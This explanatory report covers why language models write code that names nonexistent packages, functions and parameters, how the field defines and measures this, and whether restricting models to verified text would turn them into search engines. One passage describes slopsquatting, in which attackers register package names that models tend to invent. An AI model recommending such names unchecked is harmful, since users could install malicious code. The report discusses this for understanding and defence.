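# Hallucinated code: why language models invent packages and functions, and what preventing it costs

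## What counts as hallucinated code

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software. They learn from enormous collections of text and code, and they produce new text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. The code they write sometimes refers to things that don't exist, such as a function nobody wrote, a setting that a real function doesn't accept, or a software package nobody published. Researchers call this hallucinated code. The same process of prediction also produces useful programs that no one has written before, which is why some people argue that a model restricted to verified material could only search and quote.

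The Python program below contains three inventions. It is meant to fit a line through some exam results and then rank them from best to worst.

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import tabletidy_lite                                          # no such package

exams = pd.DataFrame({"hours": [2, 5, 9], "mark": [48, 61, 77]})
trend = np.linear_regression(exams["hours"], exams["mark"])    # no such function
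ranked = exams.sort_values("mark", descending=True)            # no such parameter
```

NumPy and pandas are real libraries (collections of ready-made code) for numerical work and tables, respectively. The name `tabletidy_lite` is made up for this example. Python first parses the file (checks its grammar) and finds no errors. It then runs the lines in order until it reaches `import tabletidy_lite`. It finds no installed code under that name, so it stops with a `ModuleNotFoundError` and doesn't run the lines below.

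Suppose the programmer deletes it. The program then stops at `np.linear_regression`, a plausible name for a function that NumPy doesn't have. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of an invented library function. This time the error is an `AttributeError`, which Python's *Built-in Exceptions* page defines as the error for a failed reference to a part of an object. If the programmer deletes that line too, the last line fails with a `TypeError`. The pandas manual page for `sort_values` lists a parameter `ascending` but no `descending`, so the working version is `ascending=False`.

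All three failures normally raise an error, but only when the line runs. The University of Cape Town's *Errors and exceptions*, a textbook chapter for beginners, classes them as runtime errors, which parsing doesn't catch. An invented function in a part of the program that runs once a year can go unnoticed for a year. An invented parameter can go unnoticed even when the line runs. Under the rules in Python's language reference, an unknown parameter name causes a `TypeError` unless the function accepts arbitrary extra names, in which case the call itself goes through.

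### Tokens, training data and packages

A model reads and writes tokens, short strings that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation. A name like `linear_regression` takes several. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is sampling, and a setting called temperature, *T*, governs how often the pick departs from the favourite. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

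*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature *T* = 1 have probabilities of 94% and 6% at *T* = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at *T* = 2. At temperature 0, the software by convention always takes the top token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same output for the same prompt every time.

Repeatable output can still be false. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests. Most could not be satisfied as written because they named nonexistent software or asked for something mathematically impossible. All but one of the models ran at temperature 0, yet 54% of the responses were code with no basis in any real library or theorem.

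A model learns about libraries from its training data, which includes public code, manuals and forum posts collected up to a cut-off date. After that date, maintainers keep changing each library's API (application programming interface), the functions, parameters and types it offers to other programs. They add functions, rename parameters and delete what they no longer want to support, while the model keeps writing code for the old version. Among cases where model-written code failed to take up an API change at all, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) attributes 16.4% to code that used the old API throughout and 12.3% to code that mixed old calls with new ones.

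Programmers install libraries as packages, which they request by name. A registry is the public service that looks up the package with that name. Python's registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm, and Rust's is crates.io, named after crates, the Rust term for packages. To install NumPy, a programmer types `pip install numpy`, and the `pip` program downloads whatever PyPI has under that name, regardless of who uploaded it.

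The name in a package's install command usually matches the name in the `import` line, but it doesn't have to. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, package names on PyPI must be unique, but PyPI doesn't enforce any relationship between a package's name and its import names. The image library Pillow installs as `Pillow` but imports as `PIL`, because it began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL and its developers wanted existing users to be able to switch easily. The package `attrs` provides two import names, `attrs` and `attr`. Several packages can also provide the same import name.

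Seeing `import foo` in a program is therefore poor evidence that `pip install foo` will fetch the right software, and the guide warns that it may fetch something malicious. This also affects counts of invented packages. A count that relies on looking up import names on PyPI can mark genuine code as invented, or miss an invented import because an unrelated project has the same name.

### A conflict with outside facts

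The definition that best fits the exam program comes from Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, a study of tools that inspect code without running it. They start from a textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, which defines a hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take those facts to be the existing libraries, their APIs and any context the user supplied. Missing packages, functions and parameters all conflict with these facts, as does passing a library function the wrong type of data when the library explicitly defines the type. They also suggest testing whether the code "would work if imagined functions or arguments existed".

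The facts that generated code can get wrong include the user's own code. A call to `load_exam_results()` in a project that has no such function is as much an invention as `np.linear_regression`. The software engineering professor Michael Pradel argued in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that such inventions may be more likely in a company's private code, because a model trained on public data has never seen that code.

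Three versions of the ranking line mark off the neighbouring kinds of mistake:

```python
exams.sort_values("mark", ascending=False       # syntax error: the bracket never closes
exams.sort_values("mark")                       # runs, but puts the lowest mark first
exams.sort_values("mark", descending=True)      # hallucination
```

The unclosed bracket breaks Python's rules, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare such errors to bad grammar in a sentence. The version without a second parameter is valid Python and agrees with the pandas manual, but it does the opposite of what the programmer wanted. Of the three, only `descending` conflicts with a fact outside the program.

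Dasu and colleagues use a nearly equivalent definition, under which code is hallucinated if even a perfect debugger couldn't repair it without changing what it refers to. A sorting routine that splits its list at the wrong place is not hallucinated, because the algorithm is real and the fix is a boundary condition. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is, because the module doesn't exist and the only fix is to import something else. Their definition also covers some code that the exam program doesn't illustrate. A routine described as factoring numbers in polynomial time by the fictional "Jordan-Perron" method counts as hallucinated even if it calls only real functions, because the description is false.

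Whether a package or function exists depends on the date and version, and the evidence does not always separate invented code from real code that fails to run. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count any `ModuleNotFoundError`, `ImportError`, `AttributeError` or `TypeError` as a hallucination. Their examples include `tf.Session()`, which was a standard call in version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was not installed on the test machine. They also reviewed 600 cases by hand and, in two of their three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), traced more than a third of the cases to tasks that left the form of the input or output unclear.

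*LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the version histories of libraries, handles the dating problem better. It labels a name "Unknown" if the name appears in no recorded version of the library, and "Anachronistic" if the name existed only in a version other than the one in use. This report counts both as hallucinated code because both conflict with the library in use.

### Wider definitions

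Plenty of researchers draw the border much further out. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CodeHalu*, call code hallucinated when it looks plausible but "cannot execute as expected or fails to meet specified requirements". They treat errors as a subset of hallucinations and sort the whole into four types:

- Mapping hallucinations confuse kinds of data, or reach for a list position that is not there.
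- Naming hallucinations use undefined variables, missing attributes or non-existent modules.
- Resource hallucinations exhaust memory or overflow a numerical limit.
- Logic hallucinations give the wrong answer, or trail off into repetition.

*CodeTD* (2026), which proposes a detector for faulty code, defines hallucination as any code that does not solve the problem in the prompt.

The review by Gao and colleagues falls between the narrow and broad definitions. It defines hallucinations by their "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements", which is close to the narrow sense. But its table of categories also includes a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, an algorithm too slow for its job, and a program that writes to a folder without checking that the folder exists. The review lists the difference between hallucinations and ordinary mistakes among the field's unsolved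 problems.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts code as hallucinated if it conflicts with the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge, and the conflict is obvious without further reasoning. For example, if a task sets the value of a number sequence at position 1 to 3, a program that puts 1 there counts as hallucinated. A program that gets the starting values right but then reads a later value before computing it has a reasoning error, which does not count. The paper reports 1,212 hallucinated passages in 3,120 programs from five models. Of these passages, 26% got a library or the project wrong and nearly 40% contradicted the request. The definition's weakness is that separating hallucinations from reasoning errors depends on a guess about cause. The paper concedes that the output alone often cannot show whether a model lost track of a fact or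 made a mistake in reasoning, so it counts only obvious conflicts.

The choice of definition can change the measured hallucination rate about tenfold. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 1,000 data-science problems, and its code passed the tests on 34.2% of them. Under *CodeTD*'s definition, the other 65.8% were hallucinated, but the four error types used to approximate the narrow definition appeared in 6.7% of the responses.

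Rates vary even more within *CodeHalu*, where GPT-4's hallucination rate was 0.57% for the subtype that covers non-existent modules and 85.76% for wrong logic. These figures don't measure how often GPT-4 hallucinates in everyday programming, because Tian and colleagues tested each type on tasks selected for provoking it, and they drew all the tasks from a collection of programming puzzles that seldom call for outside packages. Code Llama 7B had a rate of zero for non-existent modules in *CodeHalu*, but it produced hallucinated code for 90% of the requests in *Refusing the Impossible*, many of which name a fictional package.

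Logic errors and invented library features also seem to need different remedies. *CodeTD* reports that about 78% of incorrect programs contain logic errors, and that tools that inspect code without running it are therefore "of little help". Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools flagged up to 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the benchmark. The results differ because the tools can check whether a name exists but not whether the code does what the programmer meant.

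The narrow definition is the one that matters for the argument about search engines, because restricting the names a model can use could, at least in principle, prevent hallucinations in that sense. One can then ask what drawbacks the restriction would have. The wide definition also covers code such as `exams.sort_values("mark")`, which consists entirely of verified parts but ranks the students from lowest mark to highest when the highest should come first. Restricting the model to verified material could not have prevented that error.

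### Why code suits the study of hallucination

Running the code exposes an invented method, whereas a false sentence in an essay is caught only by a reader who knows better. The programmer Simon Willison makes this point in his blog post *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), which describes running the code as fact-checking that takes no extra effort. He worries far more about bugs that cause no error when the code runs, which he treats as separate from hallucinations.

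Hallucinated code can often be detected without running it. Pylint, a code checker, reports *unexpected-keyword-arg / E1123* when a call contains a parameter the function does not define. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a checker that finds invented classes and constants by looking them up directly in a library's documentation. For a method called on an object, the checker must first work out the object's type before it can use the documentation to tell whether the method is invented or belongs to a different type.

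These checks are possible because some kinds of names come from a finite list. At any moment PyPI holds a definite set of package names, and a given version of NumPy has a definite set of functions. History and medicine have no comparable lists. Which list matters most depends on the programming language. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software, more than 76% of the API hallucinations found in Ruby and PHP were imports of non-existent packages. In Go, 23% were imports of non-existent packages and 71% were non-existent functions inside real packages.

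Automated checks catch only some hallucinated code. Of the hallucinations Dasu and colleagues collected, 47% would fail when someone tried to install, import or compile the code. Another 43% would run normally, and the only false part was a claim in a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation. This split is due in large part to their many requests for mathematical impossibilities. On requests for fictional packages and features, 77% would fail and 18% would run, typically because the model had written ordinary working code and given it the fictional name.

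A successful lookup can also be misleading. When asked for a way to read oscilloscope files, one model in the same study recommended `pip install pywfm`. PyPI does have a package called `pywfm`, but it is a 2015 tool for an unrelated statistical method. New packages can also be added to the list, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, and later lookups will find it. This practice is known as slopsquatting.

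## The claim that a model held to verified text becomes a search engine

The best-known version of the claim comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. Chiang begins with an example from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy showed all three as 14.13. The copier saved space by storing one image for regions that looked alike, and it had used the same image for all three labels. This is lossy compression, which discards part of the original and fills the gaps with an approximation. Lossless compression, the usual kind for text files and programs, restores the original exactly.

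Chiang describes a language model as a lossy copy of the web and compares its hallucinations to the wrong room labels, which misled people because they were perfectly sharp. An invented function such as `np.linear_regression` likewise looks as crisp as a real one. Chiang then imagines a lossless ChatGPT that answers every question with a word-for-word quote from a web page, and says people would think it "only a slight improvement over a conventional search engine". He meant to show that the technology is less impressive than it seems, although the passage taken alone sounds like a defence of hallucination. He argues that paraphrase makes the program look as if it understood its material, and he ends the essay by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original.

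Later that month Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on the Bing search engine, drew the opposite conclusion. "Hallucinations = creativity", Parakhin wrote on Twitter, adding that clamping down on them was possible but "super-boring", because the system would then say "I don't know" all the time or read out search results, which are sometimes wrong too. *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes the post and says the account is confirmed as Parakhin's. Parakhin's complaint about Bing was that it sounded too confident when it had little basis for its answer.

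Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, put the claim succinctly in December 2023. In a post that Simon Willison's Weblog reproduces, he wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do". In his account, a prompt starts a dream that is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it turns out false. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* quotes his comparison of a language model, which is "100% dreaming and has the hallucination problem", with a search engine, which is "0% dreaming and has the creativity problem".

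Karpathy was talking about the bare model, though, and distinguished it from an assistant built on top of it. People who quote only the line about dreaming leave out that half of the post. Hallucination is a problem in an assistant, and Karpathy listed ways to reduce it: fetching documents for the model to work from, comparing several answers to the same question, having the model check its own work, reading signs of uncertainty from its internal activity, and giving it tools. None of these turns the assistant into a search engine.

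Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said something similar that autumn. He attributed much of the systems' power to their ability to "come up with new ideas and be creative", according to Nautilus' *When AI Hallucinates* (2023). Oliver Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, replied that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates creativity with error, but it doesn't show whether a language model can do the same.

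### Blurry copy or random sample

In Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), published a week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to the compression analogy. He argued that a JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, while ChatGPT doesn't have to recreate any particular Wikipedia article, because many different articles would explain the topic as well or better. He compared training, which removes the randomness from human writing, to removing the water from orange juice to make concentrate. Generation then puts some randomness back.

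The mathematical version uses Kolmogorov complexity. Write *K*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that prints a text *x*. Now take a program *p* that describes a whole set of *m* possible articles, with *x* among them. To single out *x*, one needs *p* plus about log₂ *m* further bits, and for the best such *p*

|*p*| + log₂ *m* ≈ *K*(*x*).

If the set held about a million articles, it would take 20 further bits to identify one. A lossless compressor keeps those bits, while Fortnow's ideal generator discards them and picks a random member of the set. The result is a good article that nobody has written. Chiang's choice between an exact quote and a blurry approximation leaves out this possibility.

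Fortnow concedes that no algorithm can find *p* in general, and that real systems must also run in reasonable time, so they will sometimes make mistakes. A reader replied under the post that the "original picture" in Chiang's analogy could be the knowledge on the web rather than its exact wording. Both have a point about code. A program can be arranged well in many ways, so a model loses nothing by using a new arrangement. But the pandas parameter is `ascending`, and any other name for it is wrong.

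### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted above sets the claim out as an argument. Put together from their remarks, it runs roughly like this:

1. A language model writes new text by recombination, which means joining learned patterns in a way that no single training document contains.
2. Recombination produces correct new programs and invented names alike, and nothing in the process reliably separates them.
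3. The only way to get rid of the invented names is therefore to stop the recombination and release only text that somebody has already verified.
4. A system that releases only existing verified text finds passages and quotes them, which is what a search engine does.
5. So a model that cannot hallucinate is a search engine.

Step 4 is close to a definition. Step 1 is a fair description of a bare model most of the time. Chiang gives some evidence for the useful half of step 2. GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, almost always got two-digit sums right, although most of those sums did not appear on the web.

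The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least support. Chiang doesn't assert it. He distinguishes restating information in new words from outright fabrication, and says it isn't clear whether a system can do the first without the second. Karpathy in effect denies step 3, since every remedy he lists leaves the model free to recombine text and is meant to catch the errors some other way.

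Chiang's essay contains a counterexample. Chiang suggests that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. The compression would be lossless, and the calculator could also do sums that weren't in the file without making up answers. Arithmetic is an easy case because a rule decides every answer. No rule generates the names of pandas parameters, but there is a finite list of them, which a program can check. The theorems on validity (producing only correct outputs) and breadth (being able to produce many of them, including new ones) address whether step 3 holds for models in general.

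### Restricting the text, the names or the answers

"Held to verified text" can mean at least three things. A developer can require that all of the model's output come from verified documents. They can require only that certain names in the output, such as packages and parameters, appear on a verified list. Or they can leave the output unrestricted and limit which requests the model answers. Trying each one on a request shows that the claim about search engines is more plausible for some than for others.

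Suppose a tutor keeps a private file, `tuesday_group.csv`, with a pupil, a week and a mark on each line. The tutor wants the names of pupils whose latest mark is lower than their first but whose average is still above 63. Nobody has published a program for this file. A correct one is short:

```python
import pandas as pd

marks = pd.read_csv("tuesday_group.csv").sort_values("week")
by_pupil = marks.groupby("pupil")["mark"]
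slipping = (by_pupil.last() < by_pupil.first()) & (by_pupil.mean() > 63)
print(slipping[slipping].index.tolist())
```

If the whole text has to come from existing documents, the system can't write this. It can return the manual page for `groupby` and perhaps a forum answer about the first and last values in a group, but the tutor has to put them together. On this reading the claim is right, because the system is only a search engine.

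The developer might relax the rule and let the system join shorter verified passages. If a passage can be a single token, the rule excludes nothing, because `linear` and `regression` both occur in plenty of genuine code. Longer passages can still combine into hallucinated code. The fragment `ascending=False` is correct in pandas, and `np.sort(marks` is a correct start to a NumPy call. Joined, they give `np.sort(marks, ascending=False)`, which raises a `TypeError` because NumPy's `sort` has no such parameter. To prevent this, the rule has to check the join as well as the passages.

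Allowing only real pandas names, by contrast, would leave the program unchanged, because the eight it uses (`read_csv`, `sort_values`, `groupby`, `last`, `first`, `mean`, `index` and `tolist`) all exist. The restriction would still block an invention such as `descending=True`. It would also let through a program with `>` in place of the `<`, which lists pupils whose marks have gone up. One example can't show how much such allowlists usually limit what a model can write, only that they can leave an entirely new program unchanged.

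The third restriction limits which requests the system answers, not how it words the answers. How much is lost depends on how strict the developer makes it. A system that answers only when it has seen the whole program before will tell the tutor "I don't know", while one that answers whenever it is sure enough of the parts will write the program.

Parakhin's remark treats two of these restrictions as one. Restricting a model's answers too tightly leads to constant "I don't know" replies, while restricting its text leads to repeated search results. Both are boring, but they have different remedies, and checking package and function names causes neither.

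### Systems built to copy

Researchers have built models that take their text from stored documents, so there is some evidence about the strictest reading of the claim. These systems stop well short of pure quotation, and their designers usually had aims other than preventing hallucination.

The nearest-neighbour language model, from *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), looks up training examples while it writes. To prepare it, a developer runs an ordinary model over a collection of documents. At each position the system stores two things, the list of numbers by which the model represents the text so far and the token that actually came next. When the system later writes, it represents its own text in the same way and finds the *k* stored positions that are closest. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, and a neighbour at distance *d* gets a vote of weight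 exp(−*d*). The votes, scaled to add up to 1, give a probability *p*ₖₙₙ for each token, which the system mixes with the ordinary model's own probability:

*p* = *λ p*ₖₙₙ + (1 − *λ*) *p*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), a later test of the method, used 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours and set *λ* to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, so the ordinary model kept at least 70% of the weight. Suppose the model alone gives an invented parameter, `descending`, a 60% chance and `ascending` 40%, while all the neighbours are followed by `ascending`. With *λ* = 0.2, `ascending` rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. It becomes the more likely choice, but `descending` still has a 48% chance. Setting *λ* to 1 would make every token come from a stored document, but consecutive tokens could come from different documents, so the system would still be recombining text.

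Geng and colleagues found that the lookup made three open models better at predicting text of the same kind as the stored documents. It also helped a little on tasks that need mostly pattern matching, such as telling whether a film review is positive. It tended to lower scores on tasks that require joining several facts. Llama 2 7B scored 14.8% on a set of school maths problems without the lookup and 12.1% with a store of encyclopedia, news and review text. Most of the losses were smaller, often under a point, and a few scores rose, so it is safer to conclude that the lookup doesn't help reasoning than that it hurts it.

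A more telling experiment guaranteed that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. On questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 25 to 50 out of 100. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. Without that guarantee, the lookup returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* but didn't connect them with the other article. The tutor's program poses the same difficulty because each part of it is in some document, but no document contains the combination. According to Geng and colleagues' summary, *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) had already found that the method helps with only a narrow set of tokens and becomes less reliable over longer passages.

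A more radical design, described in *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023), replaces the usual vocabulary with a table of phrases from existing documents. One network turns the text so far into a vector *q*, and another turns each phrase, in its original context, into a vector *p*ₖ. The probability of choosing phrase *k* is proportional to exp(*p*ₖ · *q*), so a phrase is more likely to be chosen if its vector points the same way as *q*. Comparing *q* with every phrase in a large collection would take too long, so the system first finds the 1,024 most relevant documents and then chooses among their phrases, about 950,000 on average. It adds the chosen phrase to the text and repeats the process.

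The system copies less than the title suggests. The table also contains the 50,257 ordinary tokens of GPT-2, an early language model, so that the system can continue when no stored phrase fits. In one example, it continues a sentence about the film *Dune* with long phrases from documents, but connects them with "Before", "that" and a comma from the ordinary vocabulary. When the system always took its top choice, 58% of the copied phrases were a single word long and under 2% ran to six words, so even a system designed around copying mostly recombined very small pieces.

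Human graders compared continuations of 100 Wikipedia passages and preferred the copying system's in 48 cases and those of a conventional model of similar design in 28. They judged fluency and informativeness, but nobody checked whether the sentences were true. The formula measures how well a phrase fits the text before it, and nothing in it stops a phrase about one film from ending up in a sentence about another. The design does make updating easy. When the researchers replaced the encyclopedia with a collection of legal texts, without further training, the system beat a conventional model that they had trained on those texts.

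*Verifiable by Design* (2024) trains a model to quote more from a trusted part of its training data. The method takes several answers to the same prompt, measures how much of each appears word for word in the trusted text, and trains the model to prefer the answers with more quotation. The share of quoted text rose by 55% to 130% relative to the model before this training, with no loss in answer quality. The answers are easier to check because a reader can look up the quoted passages. But the training only makes quoting more likely, and the model can still generate any text between the quotes.

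More recent work treats copying as a narrower skill. CopySpec (2025) copies repeated passages to save time, and keeps only the tokens that the model would have chosen anyway. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can quote accurately by giving them long documents and asking them to reproduce a particular passage exactly. In the code task, the model had to explain a piece of a Python project briefly and then repeat it character for character. The paper reports frequent errors across all the kinds of text tested, in models of different families and sizes. Sometimes the model replaced a token with a plausible wrong one partway through, and sometimes it kept copying past the end of the passage.

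Their remedy, CopyGen, adds a copying mode to an existing model:

- It looks for the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the stretch is long enough, a small trained component decides whether to start copying.
- Another component proposes how many tokens to copy.
- The system goes through the proposed tokens one at a time and compares the model's score for the source token with its score for the best rival. Correct copying usually shows a wide gap, while errors cluster where the gap is close to zero.
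- A learned correction shifts the close calls, and the system outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one that fails.

Across three small models and four kinds of text, this raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms. The largest models may well need less help. Still, the result counts against the claim that a language model becomes a search engine once it is forbidden to invent. A search engine copies perfectly because it returns a stored string, while a language model has to predict the string again, token by token, and can get any token wrong. CopyGen also leaves the copying mode when the quoted passage ends, so the model still generates the explanation around the quote as usual.

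### Code that models memorise

Models sometimes regurgitate code, reproducing a passage of training data word for word or nearly so, even when the user only wanted a working program. So Chiang was wrong about some code when he wrote that anyone who looks for an exact sequence in the blurry copy won't find it.

Training raises the probability of each token that follows in the training text. One occurrence of a passage raises it slightly, while thousands of copies of a licence notice or popular helper function raise it until each token is almost certain given the ones before. Small differences in these probabilities compound over a long passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, random sampling reproduces a 100-token passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it does so more than a third of the time. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) confirmed the pattern in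 *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* by prompting models with the beginnings of training passages. Models completed more passages from memory when the model was larger, the passage had more duplicates in the training data, or the prompt was longer.

In ordinary programming, the rates of copying look low. GitHub said in 2021 that about 0.1% of suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, contained some word-for-word training code, and it later gave a figure of about 1% for matches longer than roughly 150 characters. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models and found that even the best of them produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source programs in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. The models mostly failed to give the right licence for that code. At a rate of 1%, a programmer who accepts several hundred suggestions in a month can expect a few matches.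 Many will be standard solutions that any two programmers would write alike, but some will be recognisably someone else's work.

Copilot users or their employers can switch on a filter that hides suggestions that match or nearly match public code on GitHub. The filter compares each suggestion, together with the code around it, in stretches of about 150 characters. Users who leave the filter off can see links to the matching projects and their licences.

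A filter of this kind compares text, so it can miss copied code whose text has changed. Renaming every variable in a copied function, for example, may leave no long stretches of identical text. Models make such changes without being asked, because they adapt code to the names and layout of the user's file. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every word-for-word repetition of the training data. Models still reproduced memorised material in slightly altered form, sometimes after a small change in the style of the prompt and sometimes without any change. Looser matching would catch more of these near-copies, but it would also block more of the ordinary code that thousands of people have written independently.

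The filter also conflicts with the proposal to hold models to verified text, because a system that only quoted published code would produce the copies that the filter is meant to hide. A company that wants to avoid both invented functions and copied code needs a model that recombines code, and some other way to check that the names it uses are real.

### Doe v. GitHub

Most public code comes with conditions. Open-source licences typically let others use and change the code, but they commonly require attribution, meaning that any copy must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and OpenAI's Codex reproduced their code without the notices.

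The programmers relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998. It forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name and the licence terms, or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed this claim for good. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024), he ruled that the programmers hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce code identical to theirs. He let them continue with a claim for breach of contract, on the theory that violating the terms of an open-source licence breaks an agreement.

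The programmers appealed, and on September 16, 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Miller (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, 2026). The court found that the programmers were entitled to bring the case because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint included examples in which Copilot allegedly reproduced their code "essentially verbatim", though the court did not measure how often this happens. It held that, even as alleged, the tools did not remove or alter anything, but created new works that had never contained the notices. The programmers also argued that the defendants had broken the law at the input stage, but the court declined to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it.

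The ruling leaves much undecided. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting GitHub, and its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the ruling. But even CCIA says that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, and that close similarity between two programs can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the notices. The two contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain in the case. The appeal also did not decide whether training on public code, or producing near-copies of it, infringes copyright in the ordinary sense.

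GitHub won because the court saw Copilot as a tool that writes new works. That argument would be harder to make for a tool that stored licensed files and returned passages from them, particularly if it removed the notices at the top of each file. Lan and colleagues anticipated this problem with their phrase-copying system, and they advise developers to check the copyright of every source document and to name the source when a copied phrase is long.

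A quoting system can at least do this, because it has a record of where each passage came from, which an ordinary model usually lacks. But if the tutor's program came from four published projects, the tutor might have to include four notices with it, and would have to check that the four licences allow the code to be combined.

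## How a model comes to write a name that does not exist

The argument about search engines assumes that the same process produces correct code and invented names, and that nothing in it reliably separates them. A wrong name for the Protocol Buffers package shows how that process works. Protocol Buffers is Google's format for storing and exchanging data. Its Python package is called `protobuf` on PyPI, but programs import it as `google.protobuf`. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that a model that has to install the package may write `pip install google-protobuf`, but `google-protobuf` isn't on the paper's list of real Python packages.

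### One name, token by token

Suppose the model has written `pip install` and a package name comes next. Models split names into tokens differently, but say this one uses `google`, `-`, `proto` and `buf`. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Why it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pip install` | `google` | 35% | Programs that use Protocol Buffers import `google.protobuf` |
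| `pip install google` | `-` | 90% | Many of Google's Python packages go on this way, such as `google-auth` |
| `pip install google-` | `proto` | 60% | The user asked about Protocol Buffers |
| `pip install google-proto` | `buf` | 99% | `protobuf` is a common word in code |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the wrong name a chance of about 19%. The error comes mostly from the first token. After `google-`, `protobuf` fits the question perfectly, while the real packages that start with `google-` are unrelated to it. The model can't go back and delete `google`. If `google` were the most likely first token, greedy decoding would produce the wrong name every time.

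Each step is a good prediction of what people write, but the finished string is wrong, and no step compares it with PyPI's list of packages. The model has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the install commands in its training data helped set. The name is not checked against the registry until somebody runs the command.

Some invented names result from the random choice of tokens, but many others are names that the model strongly favours. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tried settings that stop the model from picking unlikely tokens, and invented packages became slightly more common on average. They also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back.

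### Conventions carried too far

The hyphen in `google-protobuf` comes from a real convention, and a JavaScript naming convention can mislead models in a similar way. Ember, a framework for building web applications, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`. On npm, a name of this form usually belongs to an installable package, but Ember's modules come only inside its main package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. All five invented the same 104 package names, four of which were the names of Ember modules.

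Churilov suggests that the models extend the naming convention from modules to packages. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Churilov's rule for discarding correct import statements covers only Python. `import Service from '@ember/service'` is correct Ember code, so some of the 148 mentions of these four names may be correct imports.

Churilov's other explanation is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module's name or an informal one. Companies train on much the same public text, so their models learn the same wrong names. This would explain why models from four companies produce the same 104 names, but Churilov didn't test it.

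Differences between import names and install names also cause errors in checking tools. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector for invented packages that made most of its mistakes for this reason. The remedy was a hand-made list of 24 pairs of names.

Rust has a different source of confusion, because a program refers to crates and to the modules inside them with the same notation, a path such as `std::fs::File`. Here `std` is the standard library, which comes with the language, and `fs` is a module inside it. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, point out that a model can easily mistake such a module for a separate crate. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 tasks and found four recurring patterns of error. The models invented crates at similar rates, and changing the sampling settings made little difference. The shared notation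 could explain these results, but so could similar training data.

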